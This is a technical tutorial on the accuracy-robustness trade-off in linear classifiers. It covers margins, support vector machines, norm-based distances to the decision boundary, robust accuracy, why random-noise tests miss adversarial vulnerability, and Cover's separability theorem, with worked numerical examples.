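# The accuracy-robustness trade-off in linear classifiers

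## Linear classifiers, margins and two kinds of robustness

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each feature of an input by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Linear classifiers are as old as automatic pattern recognition. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, trace them to a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in 1936. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a typical modern use, deciding whether a short document is about sports. Each word in the dictionary is a feature, equal to 1 if the word appears in the document and 0 otherwise. English has more than 100,000 distinct words, but weights on a few dozen of them should be enough for reasonable accuracy.

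A linear classifier can classify ordinary inputs accurately and still change its answer when someone alters an input slightly. A single mislabeled training document can also produce a quite different classifier. Making the classifier more robust sometimes reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is called the accuracy-robustness trade-off.

### The score and the hyperplane

Write an input as a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The classifier consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per feature, and an offset b. Its score on x is

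w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b,

and the sign of the score is the predicted class, +1 or −1. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, the hyperplane. With two features it is a line, with three a plane. The weight vector points at right angles to it, and the offset slides it back and forth.

Each training example has a label y, also +1 or −1, and the classifier gets the example right when y(w·x + b) > 0. A training set is linearly separable if some w and b make this true of all n examples.

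For example, a set with minus signs at (0, 0) and (−2, −1) and plus signs at (6, 8) and (10, 10) is linearly separable, because the vertical line x₁ = 5 has both minuses on its left and both pluses on its right. The slanted line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 25 also separates the set, and it crosses the segment from (0, 0) to (6, 8) at its midpoint and at a right angle.

The two lines make the same predictions on all four examples, but they don't lie equally far from them. The Euclidean distance from an input to the hyperplane is

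|w·x + b| / ||w||,

where ||w|| is the ordinary length of the weight vector. A step parallel to the hyperplane leaves the score alone, so the shortest way there runs straight along w, and each unit of travel in that direction changes the score by ||w||. The plus at (6, 8) has a score of 25 under the slanted line, whose weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its distance is 5. Under the vertical line its score is 1, the weight vector (1, 0) has length 1, and the distance is 1.

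The margin of a separating hyperplane is its distance to the nearest training example, which is 5 for the slanted line and 1 for the vertical one.

### What training minimises

Fitting a classifier means choosing w and b from the training examples. The usual recipe takes a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on one example, and looks for the w and b with the lowest average loss on the training set. That average is the empirical risk. Three losses matter here, and all of them depend only on the label times the score, s = y(w·x + b):

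- the 0-1 loss is 1 if s ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise;
- the hinge loss is max{0, 1 − s};
- the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)).

| s = y(w·x + b) | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The 0-1 loss counts errors, which is what most people care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that minimising it is NP-hard when no hyperplane separates the data, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. When the data can be separated, every separating hyperplane has zero loss, including both the vertical line and the slanted one, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either.

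The hinge and logistic losses are convex substitutes for the zero-one loss. Every local minimum of their empirical risk is also a global minimum, so a descent algorithm won't get stuck at a worse one. The hinge loss penalizes errors and also correct answers whose scores are too close to zero. The logistic loss comes from converting the score into a probability. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025), for instance, uses one version of the linear classifier that gives class +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the true label.

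The logistic loss, in the last column of the table, never reaches zero. Doubling both w and b lowers it on every correctly classified example without moving the hyperplane. A low loss can therefore come from a long weight vector as well as from a well-placed hyperplane.

### The hard-margin classifier

The same freedom to rescale turns out to be useful for finding the largest margin. Since (w, b) and (10w, 10b) describe one hyperplane, we may pick the scale at which the closest training example has a score of exactly 1 or −1. By the distance formula the margin is then 1/||w||, and the separating hyperplane with the largest margin is the one with the shortest weight vector. This gives the hard-margin problem:

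minimise ||w||² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i = 1, …, n.

At the solution, at least one constraint holds with equality, because otherwise w and b could both shrink further. Minimizing the squared length of w gives the same w as minimizing the length, but makes the problem a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

On the graph paper, dividing the slanted line's coefficients by 25 gives w = (0.12, 0.16) and b = −1. The length of w is 0.2, so the margin is 1/0.2 = 5, as before. The vertical line already has the right scale, with w = (1, 0) and b = −5, and its margin is 1. No separating line can have a margin larger than 5, because the nearest plus and minus are 10 apart and the line must cross the segment between them at a point within 5 of one end. The slanted line is therefore the hard-margin classifier for these four examples.

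Cortes and Vapnik date the idea of this hyperplane to 1965. In *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992), Boser, Guyon and Vapnik turned it into a practical training method that also handles curved boundaries. Cortes and Vapnik (1995) extended the method to data that no hyperplane separates. Their paper defines the margin as the full gap between the classes, 2/||w||, which is twice the margin used here.

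If every training example moves by less than the margin, the hyperplane still separates them all. In this sense, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) describes the hard-margin classifier, which has the largest margin, as the most robust model against Euclidean perturbations. But the guarantee covers only the training examples, and a new input may lie much closer to the hyperplane than any of them. The margin also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 makes the margin ten times larger without changing the problem, so a margin is informative only relative to the typical size of the inputs.

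The examples that sit exactly at the margin, with yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = 1, are the support vectors. In the drawing they are (0, 0) and (6, 8). The solution has the form

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0,

and αᵢ is zero for every example that is not a support vector. (Here both support vectors have α = 0.02, and 0.02 × (6, 8) is indeed (0.12, 0.16).) Erase the plus at (10, 10), fit again, and the same line comes back. Support vectors are often a small minority: Cortes and Vapnik reported that on a real-life problem their number could be as low as 3% of the training set.

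### The soft-margin classifier

We now add a fifth example at (3, 0) with the label +1, on the minus side of the slanted line. The set is still linearly separable, so the hard-margin classifier has to move to classify the new example correctly. If the new example were between the two minuses, no line would separate the set and the hard-margin problem would have no solution.

The soft-margin classifier avoids both outcomes by letting examples break the constraint at a price. Each example gets a violation ξᵢ (a "slack variable" in most textbooks), and the problem becomes:

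minimise ½||w||² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

An example with ξᵢ = 0 meets the margin requirement. One with ξᵢ between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the hyperplane but too close to it, and one with ξᵢ above 1 is on the wrong side. The new example's score under the slanted line is −0.64, so keeping that line means a violation of 1.64, which adds 1.64C to the objective. The constant C sets how heavily the objective penalizes violations relative to the length of the weight vector.

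In lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, a soft-margin classifier is pictured as moving each example that violates the margin to where it would respect it, with a penalty for the move, and then solving the hard-margin problem on the altered data. The support vectors therefore include examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the hyperplane, as well as those exactly at the margin.

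For any fixed w and b, the smallest permitted violation is the hinge loss. The soft-margin problem is therefore empirical risk minimisation with the hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of w. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write it as λ||w||² plus the average hinge loss. The two forms agree when C = 1/(2λn), so a setting copied from one source to another may need converting.

### Measuring a change, and accuracy under change

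So far "distance" has meant straight-line distance. For attacks on inputs, other ways of measuring size are just as common, and the choice matters more than it may seem. For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d):

- the Euclidean norm ||δ||₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries;
- the largest-coordinate norm ||δ||_∞ is the largest absolute entry;
- the sum-of-absolute-values norm ||δ||₁ adds up all the absolute entries.

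The change (3, −4) has size 5 in the Euclidean norm, 4 in the largest-coordinate norm and 7 in the sum of absolute values. These sizes can differ far more when there are many features. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 features is a change of 1 in the Euclidean norm, 0.01 in the largest-coordinate norm and 100 in the sum of absolute values. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) notes that work on robust training typically uses the Euclidean or the largest-coordinate norm, and that the largest-coordinate norm is more common in practice. Whichever norm measures changes to the input, the formula for distance measures w in the corresponding dual norm.

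Clean accuracy is the share of new, unperturbed examples that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the worst perturbation within a budget ε, that is, the share for which

y(w·(x + δ) + b) > 0 for every δ with ||δ||_p ≤ ε.

The subscript p denotes the norm. A robust accuracy figure is not usable without its norm and ε, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both in its specification of robustness. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include no change at all, so an example the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure under both measures.

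Suppose four new examples fall on the four original points of the drawing. Both lines have a clean accuracy of 100%. With a Euclidean budget of ε = 4, the slanted line keeps a robust accuracy of 100%, because its nearest example is 5 away. The vertical line drops to 75%, because the plus at (6, 8) is only 1 away from it and the other three are at least 5 away.

### Two different things called robust

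Robust accuracy takes the hyperplane as given and disturbs the input. One can also disturb the training set, fit again, and see how far the hyperplane moves. People use "robust" for good behaviour in either case, and the two are easy to confuse because the margin comes up in both. (Boser and colleagues also used the word for something else again, a classifier whose answers hold up under small errors in w itself.)

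Resistance to input changes is a property of a particular hyperplane, so anyone who has w and b can compute it without knowing how they were chosen. Resistance to training-set changes depends on the fitting procedure and its data. To assess it, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David replace one training example with a fresh one, train again, and compare the two classifiers' losses on the example they removed. If the difference is small on average, they call the procedure stable. Other versions of this test delete an example or flip its label.

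A classifier can be robust to changes in its inputs but not to changes in its training data. No Euclidean change smaller than 5 to any of the four examples changes the slanted line's classification of it. But if the fifth example, the plus at (3, 0), is added to the training set, the hard-margin procedure chooses the vertical line x₁ = 1.5 instead. This one point, which could be a labelling mistake, turns the line by 53 degrees and cuts the margin from 5 to 1.5. Boser and colleagues warned in 1992 that their classifier was very sensitive to atypical examples near the boundary.

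The opposite case is a procedure that ignores its training data and always returns the vertical line x₁ = 5. Deleting or mislabeling training examples doesn't move the line, so the procedure is perfectly stable. But the line misclassifies the plus at (6, 8) if that input shifts more than one unit to the left.

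## Measuring how small a change flips a decision

Resistance to input changes is the easier kind of robustness to measure. For a linear classifier, one division per example gives the exact answer.

### The distance formula in any norm

Adding a change δ to an input x changes its score by w·δ, wherever x lies. The dual norm of w is the largest score change that a change of size 1 can cause:

||w||_q = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ||δ||_p ≤ 1,

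where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and p = ∞ goes with q = 1. A change of size t can therefore move the score by at most t||w||_q. To bring x to the hyperplane, the change has to cancel the whole score, so its size must be at least |w·x + b| / ||w||_q. That size is also enough: take the δ that attains the maximum, point it against the score and rescale it. Hence

distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ||w||_q.

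*Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) gives an explicit formula for the point on a plane nearest to a given point, in an arbitrary norm. The proof in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ||w||_q ||δ||_p, which is the "at most" step above.

The smallest change that flips a decision depends on the norm used to measure it. Under a Euclidean limit, the most effective change is parallel to w. Under a limit on the largest coordinate, changing one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move, so every feature moves by the full amount in whichever direction pushes the score toward the decision boundary. The score then shifts by that amount times the sum of the absolute weights. Under a limit on the sum of absolute changes, it is most effective to change only the feature with the largest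 absolute weight.

Take w = (3, −4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), which has a score of 6 − 4 = 2.

| Norm limiting the change | Dual norm of w | Distance | Cheapest change | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) | (1.76, 1.32) |
| Largest coordinate | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286) | (1.714, 1.286) |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) |

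All three new inputs have a score of 0, and a slightly longer step in the same direction changes the predicted class. Each row measures distance differently, so the smallest number in the distance column doesn't identify the most dangerous attack. The change in the middle row has a Euclidean length of 0.404, a little more than the Euclidean minimum.

For a single classifier, changing the norm doesn't change which inputs lie closest to the hyperplane, because every distance is divided by the same number. But the choice of norm can change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a second classifier has w = (5, 0) and also gives an input a score of 2. The input's Euclidean distance to the hyperplane is 0.4, the same as for w = (3, −4). The second classifier is more robust in the largest-coordinate norm (0.4 against 0.286) but less robust in the sum of absolute values (0.4 against 0.5).

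The formula also applies to margins. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) gives the distance between the hyperplanes with scores 1 and −1 as 2/||w||_q, so the margin of a hard-margin classifier in any norm is half that, 1/||w||_q.

### The robust-accuracy curve

To judge a fitted classifier, choose the norm, set aside examples that played no part in training, and compute for each one

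y(w·x + b) / ||w||_q.

An example's signed distance, y(w·x + b)/||w||_q, is its distance to the decision boundary, counted as positive if the classifier labels it correctly and negative if not. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers y(w·x + b) by ε||w||_q, so the classifier still gets the example right if and only if the signed distance exceeds ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of held-out examples whose signed distance is above ε. Sorting the signed distances once gives robust accuracy at every ε. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy starts at the clean accuracy and falls in steps.

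For instance, let ten held-out examples have signed distances −0.3, 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The minimum here is −0.3, which only shows that the classifier got at least one example wrong. Even without mistakes, the minimum depends on a single example, perhaps an odd or mislabelled one, and it tends to fall as the test set grows. The median (0.55 here) and the low percentiles are steadier and should be reported with it. They are also easy to interpret. If the 5th percentile of the signed distances is 0.2, an attacker who can move each example by up to 0.2 leaves about 95% of the answers correct. Low percentiles need a decent number of examples, though, because only ten of 200 held-out examples lie below the 5th percentile.

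Switching to another norm rescales every signed distance by the same factor, which stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally. The curves for two classifiers may cross, and then neither is more robust at every ε.

These figures are exact as long as the features can take any value. Real features are often restricted: a pixel has a darkest and a brightest value, and a word is either in a document or not. If the smallest change that would flip the decision falls outside the permitted range, the true distance is larger than the formula gives, so the formula is a conservative estimate of robustness.

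For most neural networks no such formula exists, so testers search for a small change that flips the answer. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried 256 step lengths along the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The length of a step that flips the answer is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but a failed search proves very little. For a linear classifier, no search is needed because that direction is the shortest Euclidean path to the boundary.

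### Why random noise misleads

Another test, which seems to take less computation, is to add random noise to the inputs and count how often the classifier's decision changes. In high dimensions, a very brittle classifier can pass this test.

Suppose the noise has length r and a random direction. If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along w, the score changes by ||w|| times the noise's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to r², and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages r²/d. The typical score change is therefore r||w||/√d. The worst change of the same length moves the score by r||w||, √d times as much.

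Let d = 10,000, let every weight be 1 or −1, and let the input have a score of 100. The weight vector has length 100, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 1. The absolute weights add up to 10,000, so an attacker who can change every feature needs to move each one by only 0.01. Random noise of length 1 typically moves the score by about 1. To move it by 100, the noise needs a length of about 100, which changes each feature by about 1, a hundred times the attacker's change. Half of all draws raise the score, and even at this length only about one draw in six flips the decision.

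Shorter noise almost never does. If an input lies at distance D from a flat boundary and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius r around it, Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of a flip is at most

½(1 − D²/r²)^(d/2).

With D = 1 and d = 10,000, the bound is about two in a million at a radius of 20 and less than one in 10²² at a radius of 10. Someone could therefore test this input with random noise ten times as long as the smallest change that flips the decision, and not see it flip in any practical number of trials.

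The factor of √d belongs to Euclidean noise, for which Fawzi and colleagues had already proved it. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, extended the comparison to other norms. There the ratio between the noise size that causes flips at some small fixed rate and the distance to the boundary is about

d^(1/p) ||w||_q / ||w||₂,

up to constants that depend on the rate. For a weight vector with a random direction this is still of order √d in the largest-coordinate norm. But a classifier that uses only one feature is an exception: noise that shifts every feature by up to ε shifts that one by up to ε as well, and the gap between random and worst-case noise disappears. Noise with correlated features can also close the gap. In the extreme case all of the noise lies along w, and a flip then takes noise only about as long as the distance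 itself.

Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which a classifier looks excellent in ordinary testing and under noise, yet nearly every input is vulnerable. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, the centres of the balls lie a small distance apart, and the hyperplane runs halfway between them. Take centres 0.1 apart, 10,000 features and inputs spread evenly through the balls. Their bounds then give:

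- a clean error of at most about 2 in a million;
- a change of length 0.1 that defeats the classifier on all but about 2 inputs in a million;
- an error rate of at most about 3 in 100,000 when the noise comes from a ball of radius 0.1.

Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to the flat slice through its centre. Nearly every input is therefore about 0.05 from the hyperplane and on the correct side, even though the balls overlap heavily. The same perturbation also flips the decision for a whole class, because the score change w·δ doesn't depend on the input.

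A gap between the classes makes the noise test worse at finding the weakness. The paper compares two half-balls separated by a gap with two that touch. As the number of features grows, the chance that random noise flips an answer goes to zero for the separated half-balls. When the half-balls touch, many inputs lie so close to the hyperplane that noise flips a fixed share of inputs in any dimension. A classifier with a clear margin can therefore pass a noise test with noise much larger than a successful attack.

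The same pattern appeared in image-classification networks. Sutton and colleagues trained a network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Median test accuracy was 95.8%, but their attack caused misclassification of 90% of the test images that the networks had classified correctly. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. With noise up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one perturbation changed the classification for 0.17% of the images, rising to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. Adding noise during training barely reduced the vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy.

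The 41% figure is much too high for a flat boundary at the distance the attack found. With 3,072 features and noise ten times as long as that distance, the bound above allows at most about one flip in 10 million draws, or flips in about 2 of 10,000 images after 2,000 draws each. The difference could arise because the networks' boundaries are curved or because the attack overestimated the distances. Franceschi and colleagues, however, found that flat-boundary estimates predicted the noise robustness of image networks well. The experiments support the general claim that noise misses vulnerabilities, but I would not use √d as a conversion factor for a network.

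### Which flips are the classifier's fault

Robust accuracy counts every flip as a failure, even when the flip is correct. If someone rewrites a spam message so much that it is no longer spam, the filter should change its answer.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, by Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, separates the two cases by assuming that a true linear rule exists. The true score of an input x is w⋆·x and the fitted classifier's score is w·x, both without an offset. An attack with perturbation δ is consistent if it flips the fitted classifier's decision and leaves the true score unchanged, so w⋆·δ = 0.

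For such a δ, subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from w makes no difference to the score change: w·δ = (w − νw⋆)·δ for every number ν. The attacker can therefore move the score by at most ε||w − νw⋆||_q, and the ν that makes this smallest gives a limit that some permitted δ attains. A consistent attack of size at most ε can bring x to the hyperplane exactly when

ε · min over ν of ||w − νw⋆||_q ≥ |w·x|.

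The minimum is the distance from w to the line through the origin and w⋆. In the Euclidean norm, this is the length of the component of w perpendicular to w⋆. If w points along w⋆, the distance is zero and no consistent attack exists, however large the perturbation.

In the example above, let the true weights be w⋆ = (1, −1). Only changes that move both features equally keep the true score fixed. Moving x = (2, 1) to (4, 3) brings the fitted score to 0 and keeps the true score at 1. This change has Euclidean length 2.83, about seven times the ordinary distance of 0.4. The ordinary attack moves x to (1.76, 1.32), where the true score drops to 0.44. The score is still positive, so the true class hasn't changed, but a consistent attack must keep the score itself fixed. The paper therefore treats its measures as lower bounds on vulnerability to attacks that preserve the class.

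Vilucchio and colleagues compare three error measures:

- the robust error is one minus the robust accuracy;
- the consistent robust error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong after the worst change that leaves the true score alone, including inputs it got wrong already;
- the consistent boundary error is the share it got right before such a change and gets wrong after it.

The consistent robust error is the clean error plus the consistent boundary error. Let ρ be the distance from w to the line of true weights, divided by ||w||_q. Confining the attacker to consistent changes has the same effect as cutting the budget from ε to ρε, so the consistent robust error at ε can be read from the robust-accuracy curve at ρε. In the example with the Euclidean norm, ρ is 0.14.

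The condition for a consistent attack applies to any data. To calculate how often such attacks exist, the paper assumes Gaussian inputs with independent features, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. At a fixed Euclidean budget, the probability that a consistent attack exists goes to one as d grows, unless w matches the true direction perfectly. With as many training examples as features, flipping half the answers takes a consistent change of length about 1/√d, or 1% of the input's length when d = 10,000. More data reduces all three errors, and the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary one. Under the paper's assumptions about the true weights, no finite amount of data per feature completely removes the misalignment between w and the true direction.

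### More features than the problem needs

Overparameterisation means giving a model more parameters than it needs to represent the data. Vilucchio and colleagues study its effect in a model where d hidden numbers determine the class through a linear rule. The classifier instead sees p features. When p exceeds d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden numbers and the rest are pure noise. The attacker changes the hidden numbers. They train the classifier against worst-case perturbations, with the training budget and the penalty on w set to their best values. The theory applies when n (the number of examples), d and p grow in proportion.

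Over the plotted range of p/n, adding features lowers the consistent robust error but leaves the robust error and the consistent boundary error nearly flat or slightly higher. Extra features thus make the classifier better overall while leaving slightly more of its correct answers open to attack. No single ratio of hidden numbers to features was best for every amount of data.

In the limit of very large p/n, both consistent measures reverse direction, with the consistent robust error rising and the boundary error falling. The proof covers the logistic loss with Euclidean perturbations in training and testing. The boundary error falls because the fitted weights lose their correlation with the true ones, so clean accuracy drops towards 50% and there are fewer correct answers left to attack.

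The trends over the plotted range also appeared when a small neural network with one hidden layer replaced the linear classifier on the same artificial data. On images of handwritten digits and of shoes, the boundary error again rose with overparameterisation, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. The researchers labelled these images with a linear classifier they had fitted beforehand, so that w⋆ was known. With ordinary labels, w⋆ is unknown, so the consistent measures can't be computed. The ordinary robust error can still be computed, and it is an upper bound on both.

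## Why a hyperplane that separates the training data can be brittle

The hard-margin classifier can be brittle even though it has the largest margin of any hyperplane that makes no training errors. If a single training example rules out every such hyperplane with a large margin, the largest margin left may be tiny.

### Five points

If two positive examples lie at (1, 0) and two negative ones at (−1, 0), the hard-margin classifier's boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. All four examples lie at distance 1 from it.

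Now add an odd positive example at (−1, 0.1), right beside the negatives. The set is still linearly separable, and the constraints of the hard-margin problem are:

- w₁ + b ≥ 1 for the positives at (1, 0);
- w₁ − b ≥ 1 for the negatives at (−1, 0);
- −w₁ + 0.1w₂ + b ≥ 1 for the odd example.

Adding the constraints for the ordinary positives and the negatives gives w₁ ≥ 1. Adding those for the negatives and the odd example gives 0.1w₂ ≥ 2, so w₂ ≥ 20. The vector w = (1, 20) with b = 0 satisfies all the constraints, and no shorter vector does. Its length is √401, so the margin is 1/√401, or about 0.05.

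The new line, x₁ + 20x₂ = 0, lies at 87 degrees to the old one and runs through the gap between the negatives and the odd positive. That gap is 0.1 wide, so no separating line can have a margin above 0.05.

| | Line x₁ = 0 | Line x₁ + 20x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training errors | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Signed distance of the four ordinary examples | 1 | 0.05 |
| Signed distance of the odd example | −1 | 0.05 |
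| Smallest signed distance | −1 | 0.05 |
| Average signed distance | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Classifying the fifth example correctly reduces the other four examples' distance from the decision boundary by 95%. Both lines classify new inputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) correctly, so a test of clean accuracy on those inputs would not show the difference. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, though, the vertical line has a robust accuracy of 100% on them and the tilted line has 0%.

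The smallest change that gets the positive example at (1, 0) misclassified is about (−0.002, −0.050). Nearly all of that change is in the second feature, which has the same value in all four ordinary examples. Depending on C, a soft-margin classifier can leave the one odd example on the wrong side and stay close to the vertical line.

### Why perfect separation proves little

Such a set is unlikely in two dimensions, but with many features a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling, including a random one.

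Suppose n points with d features are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, and a fair coin decides each label. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) calculated the probability that a hyperplane through the origin can separate the two classes. He credited the counting argument to earlier authors, going back to Schläfli.

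Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Let L(n, d) be the number of separable labellings of n points. When a new point arrives, each of these labellings extends to at least one separable labelling of n + 1 points. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight nudge then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for L(n, d − 1) labellings. Hence

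L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1).

A single point has two separable labellings, and repeated use of the rule gives

L(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1. Dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives

P(separable) = P(Bin(n−1, ½) ≤ d−1),

the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For n = 100:

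| Features d | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels separable | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% |

If random examples with d features keep arriving, a hyperplane without an offset can separate 2d of them on average before one makes separation impossible. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random examples per weight. An offset acts like one more feature that equals 1 for every example, so with an offset, d + 1 replaces d.

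If labels are assigned by coin toss, no classifier can expect more than 50% clean accuracy on new examples. Yet with 60 features and 100 training examples, a linear classifier would almost always make no training errors, even on these random labels.

Cover also asked to what extent separable training data determine the class of a new point. They don't determine it if one separating hyperplane puts the point on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. By the argument above, this happens for a share L(n, d − 1)/L(n, d) of the separable labellings, which is 84% for 100 examples and 50 features. The share falls only when there are many more examples than features. Cover warned that his calculation leaves out two things that help in practice: real examples cluster by class, and training methods tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the classes.

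Real labels do depend on the features, which makes separation easier still. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) quantifies this effect for logistic regression. When a hyperplane separates the data, the logistic loss has no minimum and the weights grow without limit. For Gaussian features, the paper proves that d/n has a sharp threshold. As n and d grow in proportion, the probability that the data are separable tends to 1 above the threshold and to 0 below it.

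The threshold is

h = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[max(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z, 0)²].

Here X and Z are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the label Y equals +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β₀−γX)). The constant β₀ sets the balance between the classes, and γ sets the strength of the signal. With balanced classes and no signal, the best choice is t₀ = t₁ = 0, which gives h = ½ and agrees with Cover's result. With a very strong signal, YX is almost always positive, so a large negative t₁ makes the maximum almost always zero, and h approaches zero.

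Unbalanced classes lower the threshold too. If 90% of the labels are positive and the features carry no signal, h is 0.255, so about 1,020 features are enough to separate 4,000 examples. In simulations of that size, Candès and Sur found a finite fit in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to many other models for two-class data and to feature distributions with elliptical contours, including the Gaussian.

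A linear program can check whether a training set is separable. It maximises the sum of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 0 for every example, with b and each weight between −1 and 1. If the maximum is above zero, a hyperplane separates the data, except for any examples that lie exactly on it.

### The nearest-centroid classifier and the deviation angle

Many hyperplanes may separate the same training data, and in more than three dimensions we can't see which of them run close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single number for this, the deviation angle. It compares a classifier's hyperplane with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. The nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector is the difference of the class means, μ₊ − μ₋, and its hyperplane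 perpendicularly bisects the segment between them. The deviation angle of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector w and μ₊ − μ₋.

Their argument for this yardstick uses mirror images. Reflect the mean of the positive class through the hyperplane and call the result μ′. Under the nearest-centroid classifier, μ′ is the mean of the negative class, so the shortest route across the boundary and out the other side leads to a typical negative. Under a badly tilted hyperplane, μ′ lies right next to μ₊ and still looks like a positive. Tanay and Griffin define the strength of the adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that flip the decision) as

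arctan(||μ₋ − μ′|| / ||μ₊ − μ′||),

which equals the deviation angle when the hyperplane passes through the midpoint between the means.

The angle also determines an average distance. Because the score is linear, the average signed distance of a class is the signed distance of its mean. Averaging over the two classes cancels the offset and leaves

½ ||μ₊ − μ₋|| × cos(deviation angle).

The nearest-centroid classifier therefore has the largest average signed distance of any hyperplane when both classes are weighted equally, whereas the hard-margin classifier has the largest minimum signed distance. In the five-point dataset, the odd example moves the positive mean to (1/3, 1/30), and half the distance between the means is 0.667. The hard-margin line has a deviation angle of 86 degrees, whose cosine is 0.075, and multiplying 0.667 by 0.075 again gives 0.05.

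### Tilting without losing accuracy

A large deviation angle would matter less if it always showed up as poor accuracy. Tanay and Griffin show that it need not. Choose a direction z in which the data barely vary, and write a weight vector of length 1 as

w = cos θ · u + sin θ · z,

where u is at right angles to z and both have length 1. Tilting the hyperplane means increasing θ and adjusting the offset in proportion to cos θ.

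If the data don't vary along z, we can set their z-coordinate to zero. The tilt then multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so the predictions don't change, but the points' distances to the hyperplane shrink toward zero as θ approaches 90 degrees.

With a little variance along z, a few predictions change. Suppose the data form a Gaussian cloud centred on the hyperplane, with variance v_u along u and v_z along z. A tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ then changes the predicted class of a share

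(1/π) × [arctan(√(v_z/v_u) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_u) tan θ₁)]

of the inputs. Take v_u = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, and tilt from 10% of a right angle to 90%. Only 0.2% of the predictions change, but the typical distance to the hyperplane falls by a factor of six. A tilt to 99% of a right angle changes 2% of the predictions and cuts the typical distance by a factor of about 63.

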